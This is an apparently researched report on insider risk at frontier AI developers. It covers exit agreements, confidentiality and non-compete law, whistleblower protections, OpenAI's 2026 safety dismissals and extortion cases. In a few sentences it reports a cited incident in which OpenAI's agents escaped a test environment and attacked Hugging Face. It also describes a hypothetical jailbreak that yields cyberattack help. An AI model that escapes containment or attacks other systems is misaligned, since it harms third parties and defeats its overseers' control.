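A civil suit is a better way to contain a leak quickly, and it can end by agreement. Juries.ai, a startup that simulates juries with AI, sued its fired cofounder in late 2025, accusing him of seizing company accounts. Within a month the two sides had agreed to a permanent court order barring him from using any proprietary information he had accessed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025). A judge can punish a breach of such an order as contempt of court, unlike a breach of a promise made at an exit meeting.

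Criminal investigators are more useful if the thief is likely to flee, may be working for a foreign state, or has hidden accounts that a civil search would miss. Prosecutors can also charge people with obstruction, as the U.S. Department of Justice did with the three Silicon Valley engineers it accused of taking Google's files. But the developer can't call off a prosecution once it has started, and Li's case shows that criminal and civil cases can interfere with each other. A developer that wants to pursue both should have its lawyers speak to investigators before it sends a demand letter. The letter shouldn't threaten prosecution, since California forbids lawyers to threaten criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

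Either route is a drastic response when someone has kept a few slides by mistake. If a former employee returns the material promptly, explains how they came to have it and lets someone check, the developer will usually gain more by thanking them than by suing.

### Keeping a rival's material out

Frontier developers often hire from one another, so they must also make sure that new staff don't bring in another company's secrets. OpenAI says it tells recruits that it doesn't want other companies' confidential information and requires them all to agree not to bring or use any. Like an exit certificate, this helps honest people understand the rule but does little to stop anyone else.

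Interviews deserve more attention than they usually get, because applicants want to impress. The developer can tell applicants in writing not to bring documents, code or hardware from work, and can train interviewers to set new problems and ask how the applicant would approach them. Questions about past work are lawful under Lin's ruling, but a team stuck on a training problem would still be unwise to ask a rival's engineer how the rival solved it. Recruiters should also keep their messages. OpenAI could answer the allegation about the storage link because it still had the emails and a record of what the folder contained.

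Before the first day, the new employer should ask recruits to return their former employer's equipment and say whether they still have any of its files. Anyone who finds some should consult their own lawyer before deleting them. For the first few months, the new employer can keep a recruit off the project closest to their old one. That project may be why they were hired, so this makes most sense for people who knew a rival's most valuable unpublished methods. Blocking personal cloud accounts on work computers is less disruptive. It also prevents a newer problem, where an AI coding agent finds a recruit's old notes and copies parts of them into the company's code before anyone has read the notes.

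If a rival's material turns up anyway, the developer should isolate it, stop staff from reading it, preserve a copy for the lawyers and find out who has used it. The federal act covers people who had reason to know that someone obtained a secret improperly, so a company that keeps using the material after a credible warning is in a much worse legal position than one that received it unknowingly.

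The former employer can make such a warning more useful by describing what is missing. OpenAI says that before the lawsuit, its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI for details of the missing information so that they could look for it, and that xAI didn't respond. A company in xAI's position could send a list of file fingerprints, which would let the new employer search for exact copies without seeing the files' contents. An outside examiner whom both companies trust could then look for altered versions.

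## What leavers can be asked to sign and what they may disclose

xAI's case against Xuechen Li rests partly on papers he signed, and most developers ask leavers to sign something. The usual terms restrict what people reveal, what they say about the company, where they work next and what happens to their shares. Only some of these terms protect secrets, and the law overrides parts of them so that people can report crimes and dangers.

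### Confidentiality

A confidentiality clause forbids a leaver from revealing or using the company's secret information, often for as long as it stays secret. It has the clearest security purpose of any exit term, because it covers knowledge that the developer cannot take back. The clause puts little burden on an honest leaver if its wording is specific. But when it covers all information about the company's business, a careful leaver can't tell whether they may describe their old job at a conference, and will probably say nothing.

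Courts limit confidentiality clauses that are too broad. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a trader out of his profession. Courts in other American states generally enforce clauses that cover real secrets, though some are reluctant to enforce clauses with no time limit. English courts have held since *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) that former employees must keep trade secrets but may use the general know-how they picked up at work. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly leaves people free to use experience and skills they acquired honestly.

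A developer can make the clause much more useful by adding a few examples suited to the person's job. For a pretraining researcher, the clause might classify the data mixture for an unreleased model as secret, but not the fact that she worked on pretraining. The examples should stay general, since a precise list of what she knows would itself be sensitive.

### Non-disparagement

A non-disparagement clause forbids a leaver from criticising the company, even truthfully. It does almost nothing for security, because the confidentiality clause already covers secrets and defamation law covers damaging falsehoods. Its main additional effect is to restrict honest criticism that reveals nothing confidential, which may be the most useful thing a former safety researcher can offer the public.

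California bars exit agreements that stop people discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. The ban is less useful at an AI developer, where a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. Nationally, the National Labor Relations Board held in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that employers may not offer severance in exchange for broad promises of silence. The ruling doesn't protect managers and supervisors, and the board often reverses its positions when a new president takes office. In the UK, and in EU countries under the whistleblower directive, a confidentiality clause has no effect where it would prevent a protected disclosure, which is a legally protected report of wrongdoing or danger. Outside these exceptions, a confidentiality clause that someone accepted for money is often binding.

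There is a reasonable case for the clause in a settlement, where both sides want to end a dispute, but not in an ordinary resignation. In a settlement, the clause should also bind the company, and the company should pay the leaver for agreeing to it. The leaver should remain free to raise safety concerns and to say that the clause exists.

### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete bars a leaver from working for a rival for a set time. It can protect knowledge even when the developer could not prove in court that the leaver had used it, because the leaver isn't at the rival to use it. The earlier estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given result every eight months gives a rough idea of the benefit. At that rate, the power needed falls by about 40% in six months and 65% in a year, so much of what the leaver knew will be out of date. However, the leaver's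 skills age at the same rate, and the delay does little to protect a method that might stay secret for years.

Nearly all employee non-competes are unenforceable in California, including those signed in another state. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the lack of enforceable non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because employees took ideas with them when they changed companies. This movement may benefit the industry while harming the companies that lose researchers.

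Elsewhere in the United States, the rules on non-competes vary by state. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set the rule aside and the agency dropped its appeal the following year. Minnesota bans new non-competes, Massachusetts generally limits them to a year, and Florida passed a law in 2025 allowing them to last up to four years for some highly paid staff.

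English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. The EU has no single rule on non-competes. Germany allows them for up to two years but makes the employer pay at least half of the person's previous earnings throughout, and French courts also require compensation.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had non-competes of up to a year for some UK staff, with six months for some people working on its Gemini models and a year for some senior researchers. Some were on full pay with no work to do. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. The company could not impose these terms on a researcher in California, so the protection depends more on where someone works than on what they know.

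Paid notice away from work, which the British call garden leave, comes closer to balancing the two sides' interests. The leaver stays employed and paid, but has no access and can't start another job. The developer pays for each month of delay, which discourages it from asking for a year when three months would do. English courts will enforce garden leave if the contract provides for it, and they take it into account when judging any non-compete that follows. In California an employee can usually resign at once, and a court would probably treat a notice clause that kept them from joining a rival as a non-compete. The developer can still offer pay for a longer notice period, which the leaver may decline.

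These terms make the most sense for the few people who know valuable unpublished methods. A safety evaluator's next job may be at a nonprofit or a government institute. A clause that counted those as competitors would mostly keep expertise away from the organizations that oversee the developer.

### Conditions on equity

AI developers pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. A contract may let the company cancel this equity if the leaver joins a rival or refuses to sign an exit agreement. Such a term gives the company more leverage than any other, because the equity may be most of what the person owns and the company can cancel it without a court order.

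The law also varies a great deal on whether employers can withhold or reclaim money from staff who leave or join a competitor. California's supreme court held in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965) that an employer couldn't cancel a man's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. But the supreme court of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, decided in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024) that courts should generally enforce an agreement to forfeit money for competing, without asking whether the restriction is reasonable. In *Steel v Spencer Road* (2023), England's High Court upheld a condition that staff repay a bonus if they left soon after receiving it. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2025 that an employer couldn't cancel vested virtual options just because their holder had resigned.

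Requiring departing staff to return company files before they receive extra severance pay has a plausible security purpose. Threatening to take away equity they have already earned is much harder to justify, particularly if the company wants silence in return.

### OpenAI's exit papers in 2024

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI's former exit agreement contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and forbade leavers to mention the promise. Those two terms do the least for security. People who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose vested equity.

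Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then reported that company documents bearing his signature gave OpenAI broad powers over former staff's equity. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the terms from its standard exit papers.

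OpenAI could still put pressure on former staff by leaving them out of share sales. Its equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders depended on sales that the company organised. In June 2024, after CNBC reported on this, OpenAI said that current and former staff would be able to sell on equal terms.

After the episode, thirteen current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that June. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets.

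In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed them from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed them could say so, and that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic wrote a similar commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing risk, that October. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month.

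Neither company appears to have lost any secrets as a result. The old terms may even have made leaks more likely, since a person who can't criticise a company openly has more reason to do so anonymously, with documents as proof. These are still mostly company promises, and a company can change its policy. A written release protects a leaver better, and a law that makes the release unnecessary is better still.

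### What the law protects

Several laws override a confidentiality agreement for certain reports. These laws differ in what the report must be about, who may receive it, and whether they cover former staff.

| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Covered: applies to any individual |
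| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible violation of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets | Covered: applies to any individual |
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and some people inside the company | Unclear: refers to employees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Covered by definition |
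| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Covered, if they learned of it through work |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety | The employer, a lawyer or listed regulators; others under stricter conditions | Covered |
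| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The company or the government | Appears to cover them, but is not yet law |

**The trade secret immunity** protects a leaver who gives a confidential document to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. It doesn't excuse obtaining the document unlawfully, so a former engineer who collects evidence with a key the company forgot to revoke could still face charges for the access, even if the report is protected. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer loses the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues a worker whose agreement omits it over trade secrets.

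**The SEC rule** forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the regulator, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made leavers give up whistleblower awards. People complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's old agreements had broken the same rule. The rule would cover a report that a developer had misled investors about its safety testing, but not a report about a dangerous model that the developer had described accurately.

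**SB 53** was written for frontier AI, but its protections are narrow. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out most engineers. Sayidali and colleagues note that a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act also protects reports that a developer has broken the act itself, such as by making false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they meet that threshold. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who reports a danger and then loses their job can claim retaliation. Someone who resigns before reporting is in a weaker position under SB 53, though the trade secret immunity may still help if they suspect a violation of law.

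The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the European AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive protects people who go public if they reported to the authorities and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger. This is more generous than American law, but it may be little help to an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer would sue or dismiss them under Californian law.

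The federal bill would close the largest gap in American law by protecting people who disclose dangers that are not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version of them. As of August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues described all three as proposals. Congress usually passes the defence bill in December, so it may soon accept or reject the amendment.

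Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in and told a government body. The bill's standard answers much of the objection that a broader law would let an aggrieved leaver call almost anything a danger, because the danger must be substantial and specific, and the report goes to officials or people inside the company. Federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades.

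Legal protection also has practical limits, even where a law clearly applies. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider has almost no way to tell which account is right, and a court might need years to decide.

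### The three dismissals at OpenAI

None of these laws deals well with conversations between staff and outside safety experts, which were central to a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Korbak as the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

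OpenAI said the three staff it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the three had given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but gave no details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

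The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They answer the allegations separately:

- Korbak's work with METR was part of an investigation without precedent, and OpenAI was writing the rules as it went along. He says he tried to follow them as they stood. He also says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
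- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior people supported this, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that the department failed to. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

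They also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say nobody had asked them about a board-level memo mentioned in rumours.

According to later reports, OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). People hiding a leak might use that setting, but so do many people who value privacy, including many in AI safety, so it is weak evidence of misconduct. Disappearing messages also erase the record that could have cleared an innocent person, which is a good reason to keep work conversations on a channel that saves them.

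OpenAI's case is stronger than some of its critics allow. Safety staff see some of a developer's most sensitive information, and details of how its systems are built can be valuable secrets. If each researcher decides alone what to share with outside groups, the developer has no real control over those secrets. Even an outside group with honest staff may have weaker security than the developer.

The law is probably on OpenAI's side too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He added that this didn't settle whether the dismissals were right.

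Korbak's position is unusual, however, because OpenAI had asked him to talk to METR. He wasn't acting as a whistleblower, so the dispute is about how far his permission went. If the rules were as unsettled as the letter says, he could have gone beyond them without realising it, and a warning would usually be fairer than dismissal. If the rules were clear and he ignored them, OpenAI's reaction is easier to understand. Nobody has published the rules or the messages, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

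The letter's main concern is the effect on remaining staff. It says that the writers' former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and that everyone is "left guessing where the line is". The writers are hardly neutral, but the worry makes sense. People who see colleagues escorted out without a clear explanation will probably avoid whatever seemed to cause it, which here includes helping outside auditors. The timing made this worse, because Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

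*OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and that Aschenbrenner later said he had lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers. The two and a half years after those dismissals should have given OpenAI enough time to write down what staff may share with outside researchers.

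On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They set a deadline of 13 November and asked him to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. A promise that broad would be unwise, since safety information can include working attacks on a model. A better one would name the outside groups, the kinds of information staff may give them, and a person who can approve anything else within a day or two. The developer should also give anyone it dismisses written reasons, even if it can't publish them.

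### Resigning in public

Some leavers criticise their employer without disclosing secrets. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at Anthropic and had earlier been at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture broken.

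Both statements are opinions about how a company behaves. A rival or a thief would learn nothing useful from them, so neither is a security breach. How much care Coxon's exit needed depended on the training methods he knew, as it does for any leaver.

Public criticism can still hurt a developer by putting off recruits, attracting regulators' attention and lowering morale. The developer can respond by publishing evidence that the critic is wrong or by fixing the problem, neither of which involves its security team.

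### Telling a warning from a leak

Many real disclosures fall somewhere between Coxon's post and a stolen file. Four questions help to place them.

A former employee who discloses an opinion, a date or the fact that a test failed creates little risk, but disclosing weights, unpublished methods or instructions for getting round a safeguard can do serious harm whatever the motive.

How far a disclosure spreads depends partly on who receives it. A regulator or the leaver's own lawyer can usually keep a document confidential, and a journalist may withhold parts of it. A public post makes the document available to everyone, including people who want to misuse it.

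The difference between a careful whistleblower and a careless one is often whether they disclosed more than they needed to. Someone may need to prove that a company ignored a dangerous test result, but they rarely need to publish the prompts that produced it.

A reporting channel is safe only if people can use it without losing their job or savings, and if the recipient can act on the report. An inbox run by the executive who caused the problem is not safe. Weaker channels give people more reason to take their concerns elsewhere.

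The list deliberately omits motive, because a leaver's intentions don't determine whether a disclosure reveals a real danger or causes a disaster. The exception is a leaver who demands money for staying silent, which is extortion even if the warning is true.

A disclosure, such as a summary sent to an unapproved safety group, can do well on all four questions and still breach a contract. But the developer can use the answers to decide whether to sue.

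In the first invented case, an evaluator leaves a developer in San Francisco after finding that it had released a model without finishing the biological weapons tests described in its public safety framework. She had told her manager, who said the release date was fixed. A month after leaving, she sends the state attorney general a four-page account with dates, the names of the unfinished tests and one internal email she had kept. She leaves out the test questions and the model's answers.

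This is a warning, because the account describes a possible breach of SB 53, went to an official who can investigate, and contains little that would help anyone build a weapon. The email is the weakest point, because she should have returned it when she left. But it is short, it shows that the company knew, and she gave it only to the attorney general. The trade secret immunity probably covers it if she obtained it lawfully. The developer should preserve its records, finish the tests and leave her alone. If it wants the email back, its lawyers can ask politely after the investigation.

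In the second, harder case, a safeguards engineer finds prompts that make a public model give detailed help with cyberattacks. He reports them through the company's internal channel, but nobody fixes the problem for three months. He resigns, waits two more weeks, then posts the prompts online with a long explanation of why the company can't be trusted.

His concern is real and the company handled it badly, so he does well on part of the fourth question. But he could have gone to a government AI institute, or asked an outside researcher to confirm the flaw in confidence. He does badly on the other three because the prompts work, anyone can read them, and a post saying only that a serious flaw had gone unfixed for three months would have put nearly as much pressure on the company. The post is therefore a leak, even though it contains a legitimate warning.

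The developer's first job is to block the prompts, which it should have done months earlier. It can then ask him to remove them from the post but leave the rest up, and tell him when the fix is live. It might have a good claim against him for breach of confidence, but suing him over the whole post would punish him for the criticism as well as the leak, and the next engineer to find a flaw might not report it. The developer also needs to find out why nobody acted on a report of a working attack for three months, and whether other reports are still waiting in the same queue.

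## Extortion and harassment by former staff

The safeguards engineer who posted working attack prompts asked for nothing in return. If he had first offered to keep them secret for $500,000, he would have committed extortion, which means using a wrongful threat to get money or something else of value.

### Where the law draws the line

A threat to expose wrongdoing can be extortion even if the accusation is true. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), a lawyer demanded a seven-figure sum from the dancer Michael Flatley, threatening to publicise a rape accusation and report other alleged offences to the authorities. California's supreme court held that this was extortion, whether or not Flatley had done anything wrong. Federal law also makes it a crime to demand money for not reporting a federal offence. Former employees may therefore report a developer's lawbreaking, but may not ask for money in exchange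 for keeping quiet about it.

People can legally use some threats to get money that a company owes them. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a federal appeals court considered the case of a woman who had demanded $40 million from the entertainer Bill Cosby in return for not telling a newspaper that he was her father. The court explained that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if it has no connection with a real claim to the money. But a club, for example, may threaten to post the names of members who haven't paid their dues.

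| | What the person wants | What they will do if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A fix, or nothing | Report the problem to someone else |
| Settlement offer | Money for a legal claim they believe they have | Sue |
| Bug report | A fix, and perhaps a reward under the company's published rules | Publish after a notice period that doesn't depend on payment |
| Extortion | Money or a favour they have no right to | Publish, sell or destroy something |

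Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company, saying it dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He could lawfully have offered to settle before suing. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The deadline puts pressure on the company, but paying the researcher wouldn't change it. A researcher may also ask whether the company offers a reward.

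Some messages are ambiguous. A former employee who writes "you owe me a bonus, and I know things reporters would like to hear" may be making a threat, or may just be angry and have worded a complaint badly. Unless there is immediate danger, the developer's lawyer should ask what the writer means before treating the message as a crime.

Under US federal law, threatening to damage property or reputation in order to extort carries up to two years in prison for each threat. A separate offence covers demands connected with damage to a computer and carries up to five years. In England, where Google DeepMind is based, blackmail carries up to 14 years.

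### Cases at other companies

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a former employee extorting a frontier developer. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, isn't charged with extortion, and the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). The useful cases come from other industries, and in all three cases below, the person still worked for the company when they made their first demand.

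**Nickolas Sharp** was a senior developer at a networking equipment maker that press reports identified as Ubiquiti. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he used his administrator's access to copy gigabytes of data from the company's Amazon and GitHub accounts. He changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed his sessions to make colleagues appear responsible. The company then put him on the team repairing the damage. In January 2021 he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin (about $1.9 million) to return the files and reveal a supposed way into the company's systems. When the company refused, he published some of the files.

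Sharp had hidden his location with a VPN, but an internet outage at his home briefly exposed his address, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*. Records also showed that someone had bought the VPN through his PayPal account. A few days after the FBI searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that an outside hacker had broken in. The company's shares fell about 20%, a loss of over $4 billion. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to repay about $1.6 million, according to the department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*.

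**Daniel Rhyne** was an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey. In November 2023 he scheduled tasks on its network to delete 13 administrator accounts, change the passwords of 301 users, and change administrator passwords affecting 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. Staff then received an email demanding 20 bitcoin, worth about $750,000, and threatening to shut down 40 servers a day for ten days.

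The FBI agent Timothy Lee explained how investigators traced the attack (Lee (2024), in *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne*). The attacker used a legitimate administrator account, whose password was in a company spreadsheet that someone had opened on Rhyne's laptop. The same laptop had been used to reach the hidden virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) from which the attacker worked. Building records showed Rhyne arriving minutes before some of the logins. The hidden machine and the email account that sent the demand had the same unusual password. Rhyne pleaded guilty in April 2026 (Department of Justice (2026), in *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes*) and received 32 months in prison (Townsend (2026), in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*).

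**Cameron Curry's** case most closely resembles extortion by a former staff member. He was a contract data analyst at Siemens-owned Brightly Software and used his ordinary access to copy payroll and personnel records. On 5 December 2023 he learned that his contract would end on the 15th. On 11 December he began emailing staff as "Loot", demanding $2.5 million plus $100,000 for each month of delay. He sent more than 60 emails, most of them apparently after he had left.

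Curry presented the scheme as a campaign for fair pay and threatened to report the breach to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CyberScoop's *Tech contractor for Brightly Software sentenced to 2 years in prison*. He could have taken evidence of pay discrimination to a regulator without demanding money, and that demand made his threats extortion.

The FBI identified him from hidden data in his messages, his email account details and the cryptocurrency account he had named for the ransom, according to the Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty to Trying to Extort Millions of Dollars*. He had linked that account to his mother's and sister's debit cards. After a dispute about where prosecutors should have brought the case, a jury convicted him on six counts in March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Charlotte Man For Cyber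 Extortion Scheme* (2026). In August he received two years in prison.

All three were caught through fairly basic mistakes. More careful extortionists may be missing from the public record, along with companies that paid quietly.

A developer could also face extortion from someone who took the job under a false name. The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean IT workers, hired remotely under false identities, had held employers' code and data hostage after being discovered.

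### Responding to a demand

**Testing the claim** comes first, because extortionists exaggerate. The sender of the email to Rhyne's employer claimed that all the company's backups were gone, but none of the scheduled tasks that Lee described would have deleted backups. If someone claims to have found a flaw, engineers can try to reproduce it.

If someone claims to have copied the weights, the developer can close their access and then ask for the values at ten randomly chosen positions in the file. A 4-bit value has 16 possibilities, so someone guessing blindly would get all ten right about once in a trillion attempts. Real values are somewhat easier to guess because some are more common, and a compressed copy may not match exactly. Even so, a few dozen positions would be enough to show whether the person has the weights and roughly how much of the file they have.

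Preserving evidence includes keeping the original emails, since a screenshot loses the hidden data that helped identify Curry. Anyone who had the access needed for the attack should stay off the investigation until they are ruled out, or the company may repeat the mistake made with Sharp. Investigators should be slow to name a suspect. According to the Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network*, Maxwell Schultz attacked his former employer's network after he was dismissed and used another employee's account to hide, which led to an investigation of that account.

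**Closing remaining access** means repeating the full search the developer did on the person's last day, this time looking for hidden machines and accounts they may have created. If the sender is anonymous, the developer should also change every shared secret that could have given the sender what they claim to hold.

The company should tell **police and lawyers** about the demand on the first day. Brightly told the FBI three days after Curry's first email, and agents searched his home about six weeks later. Police can compel email providers and cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers, which a company can't do alone. One person should handle all replies, keep them short and polite, and agree the wording with investigators.

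**Deciding whether to pay** can wait until the developer knows what the person holds and who they might be. Paying someone under US sanctions can be illegal even if the developer didn't know who they were, and this risk is serious with North Korean workers.

**Notifying others** depends on what the person took. European privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. A company listed in the United States has four business days to disclose a cyberattack once it decides the attack matters to investors. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI have promised to report any theft of weights within five days.

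**Protecting named colleagues** shouldn't wait for the other steps. Curry's emails included screenshots of employees' personal information, and Sharp tried to frame his co-workers. The company should tell each person that they were named before a reporter does. These employees may also need help watching for identity theft or removing their home address from public websites. Those falsely implicated by the extortionist need written confirmation once the company has cleared them.

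### Why payment is a poor remedy

Someone who has copied model weights can delete one copy on camera and keep another. The education software company PowerSchool paid a hacker after a breach in December 2024 and received a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. Months later, school districts received new extortion demands based on the same data. When British police took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit, they found data from victims who had already paid.

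Ransoming stolen weights is even worse than ransoming school records, because one secret sale to a rival or a hostile state could do most of the damage. Peter Williams, a senior manager at an American defence contractor, sold components of secret hacking tools to a Russian broker. He received 87 months in prison and had to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice. A thief could likewise sell stolen weights, then collect a ransom from the developer for supposedly destroying them.

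A threat to disclose a vulnerability is different because the developer can fix the flaw. Once the fix is deployed, the former employee can only threaten to embarrass the developer by revealing how long it took. Money spent on the fix also protects against anyone else who might find the flaw.

The best argument for payment is that it might buy time when a fix will take weeks, though slow negotiation can sometimes do the same without payment. Brightly paid Curry $7,540.92, about 0.3% of what he wanted, for reasons that aren't clear. The payment didn't end the threats. When the FBI came to search his home, he messaged the company threatening to publish its data if agents arrested him.

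If a developer decides to pay, it should tell investigators first and vet anyone who negotiates for it. Angelo Martino, a ransomware negotiator, was sentenced to 70 months in prison for conspiring with the gang that was extorting his clients, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*.

The developer also mustn't disguise the payment as a reward for a bug report. In 2016 Uber paid two hackers $100,000 through its reward programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury later convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

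### A threat to publish an unfixed flaw

Suppose an infrastructure engineer left an AI developer three months ago. At 9 am on Monday, he emails the company that a flaw lets customers read fragments of other customers' conversations. He threatens to post instructions for exploiting it unless the company sends him $400,000 by noon on Friday. He adds that he reported the flaw twice while he worked there, and that the company still owes him a $30,000 bonus.

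By 2 pm engineers have reproduced the flaw. A proper repair will take eight days, four more than he has allowed. But the flaw is in a feature that saves time by reusing earlier work, and they can switch that feature off. They do so on Monday evening and confirm that his method no longer works on the live service. His threat has lost most of its force, though replies are slower for eight days.

The security team preserves the email, checks that he no longer has access and searches the logs for signs that anyone has already used the flaw. If customers' conversations were exposed, the company may have to tell them whether or not he publishes the flaw. Its lawyers contact the FBI on Monday afternoon and agree on a short reply that acknowledges the flaw, asks him not to share it and gives him a separate contact for the bonus.

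If the company owes him the $30,000, it should pay through payroll without asking for anything in return, because he has a claim to that money, unlike the $400,000. The company also needs to find out why nobody acted on his two earlier reports.

On Friday the former employee posts the instructions, which no longer work. The company publishes its own account of the flaw, including the two missed reports, because he will probably mention them anyway.

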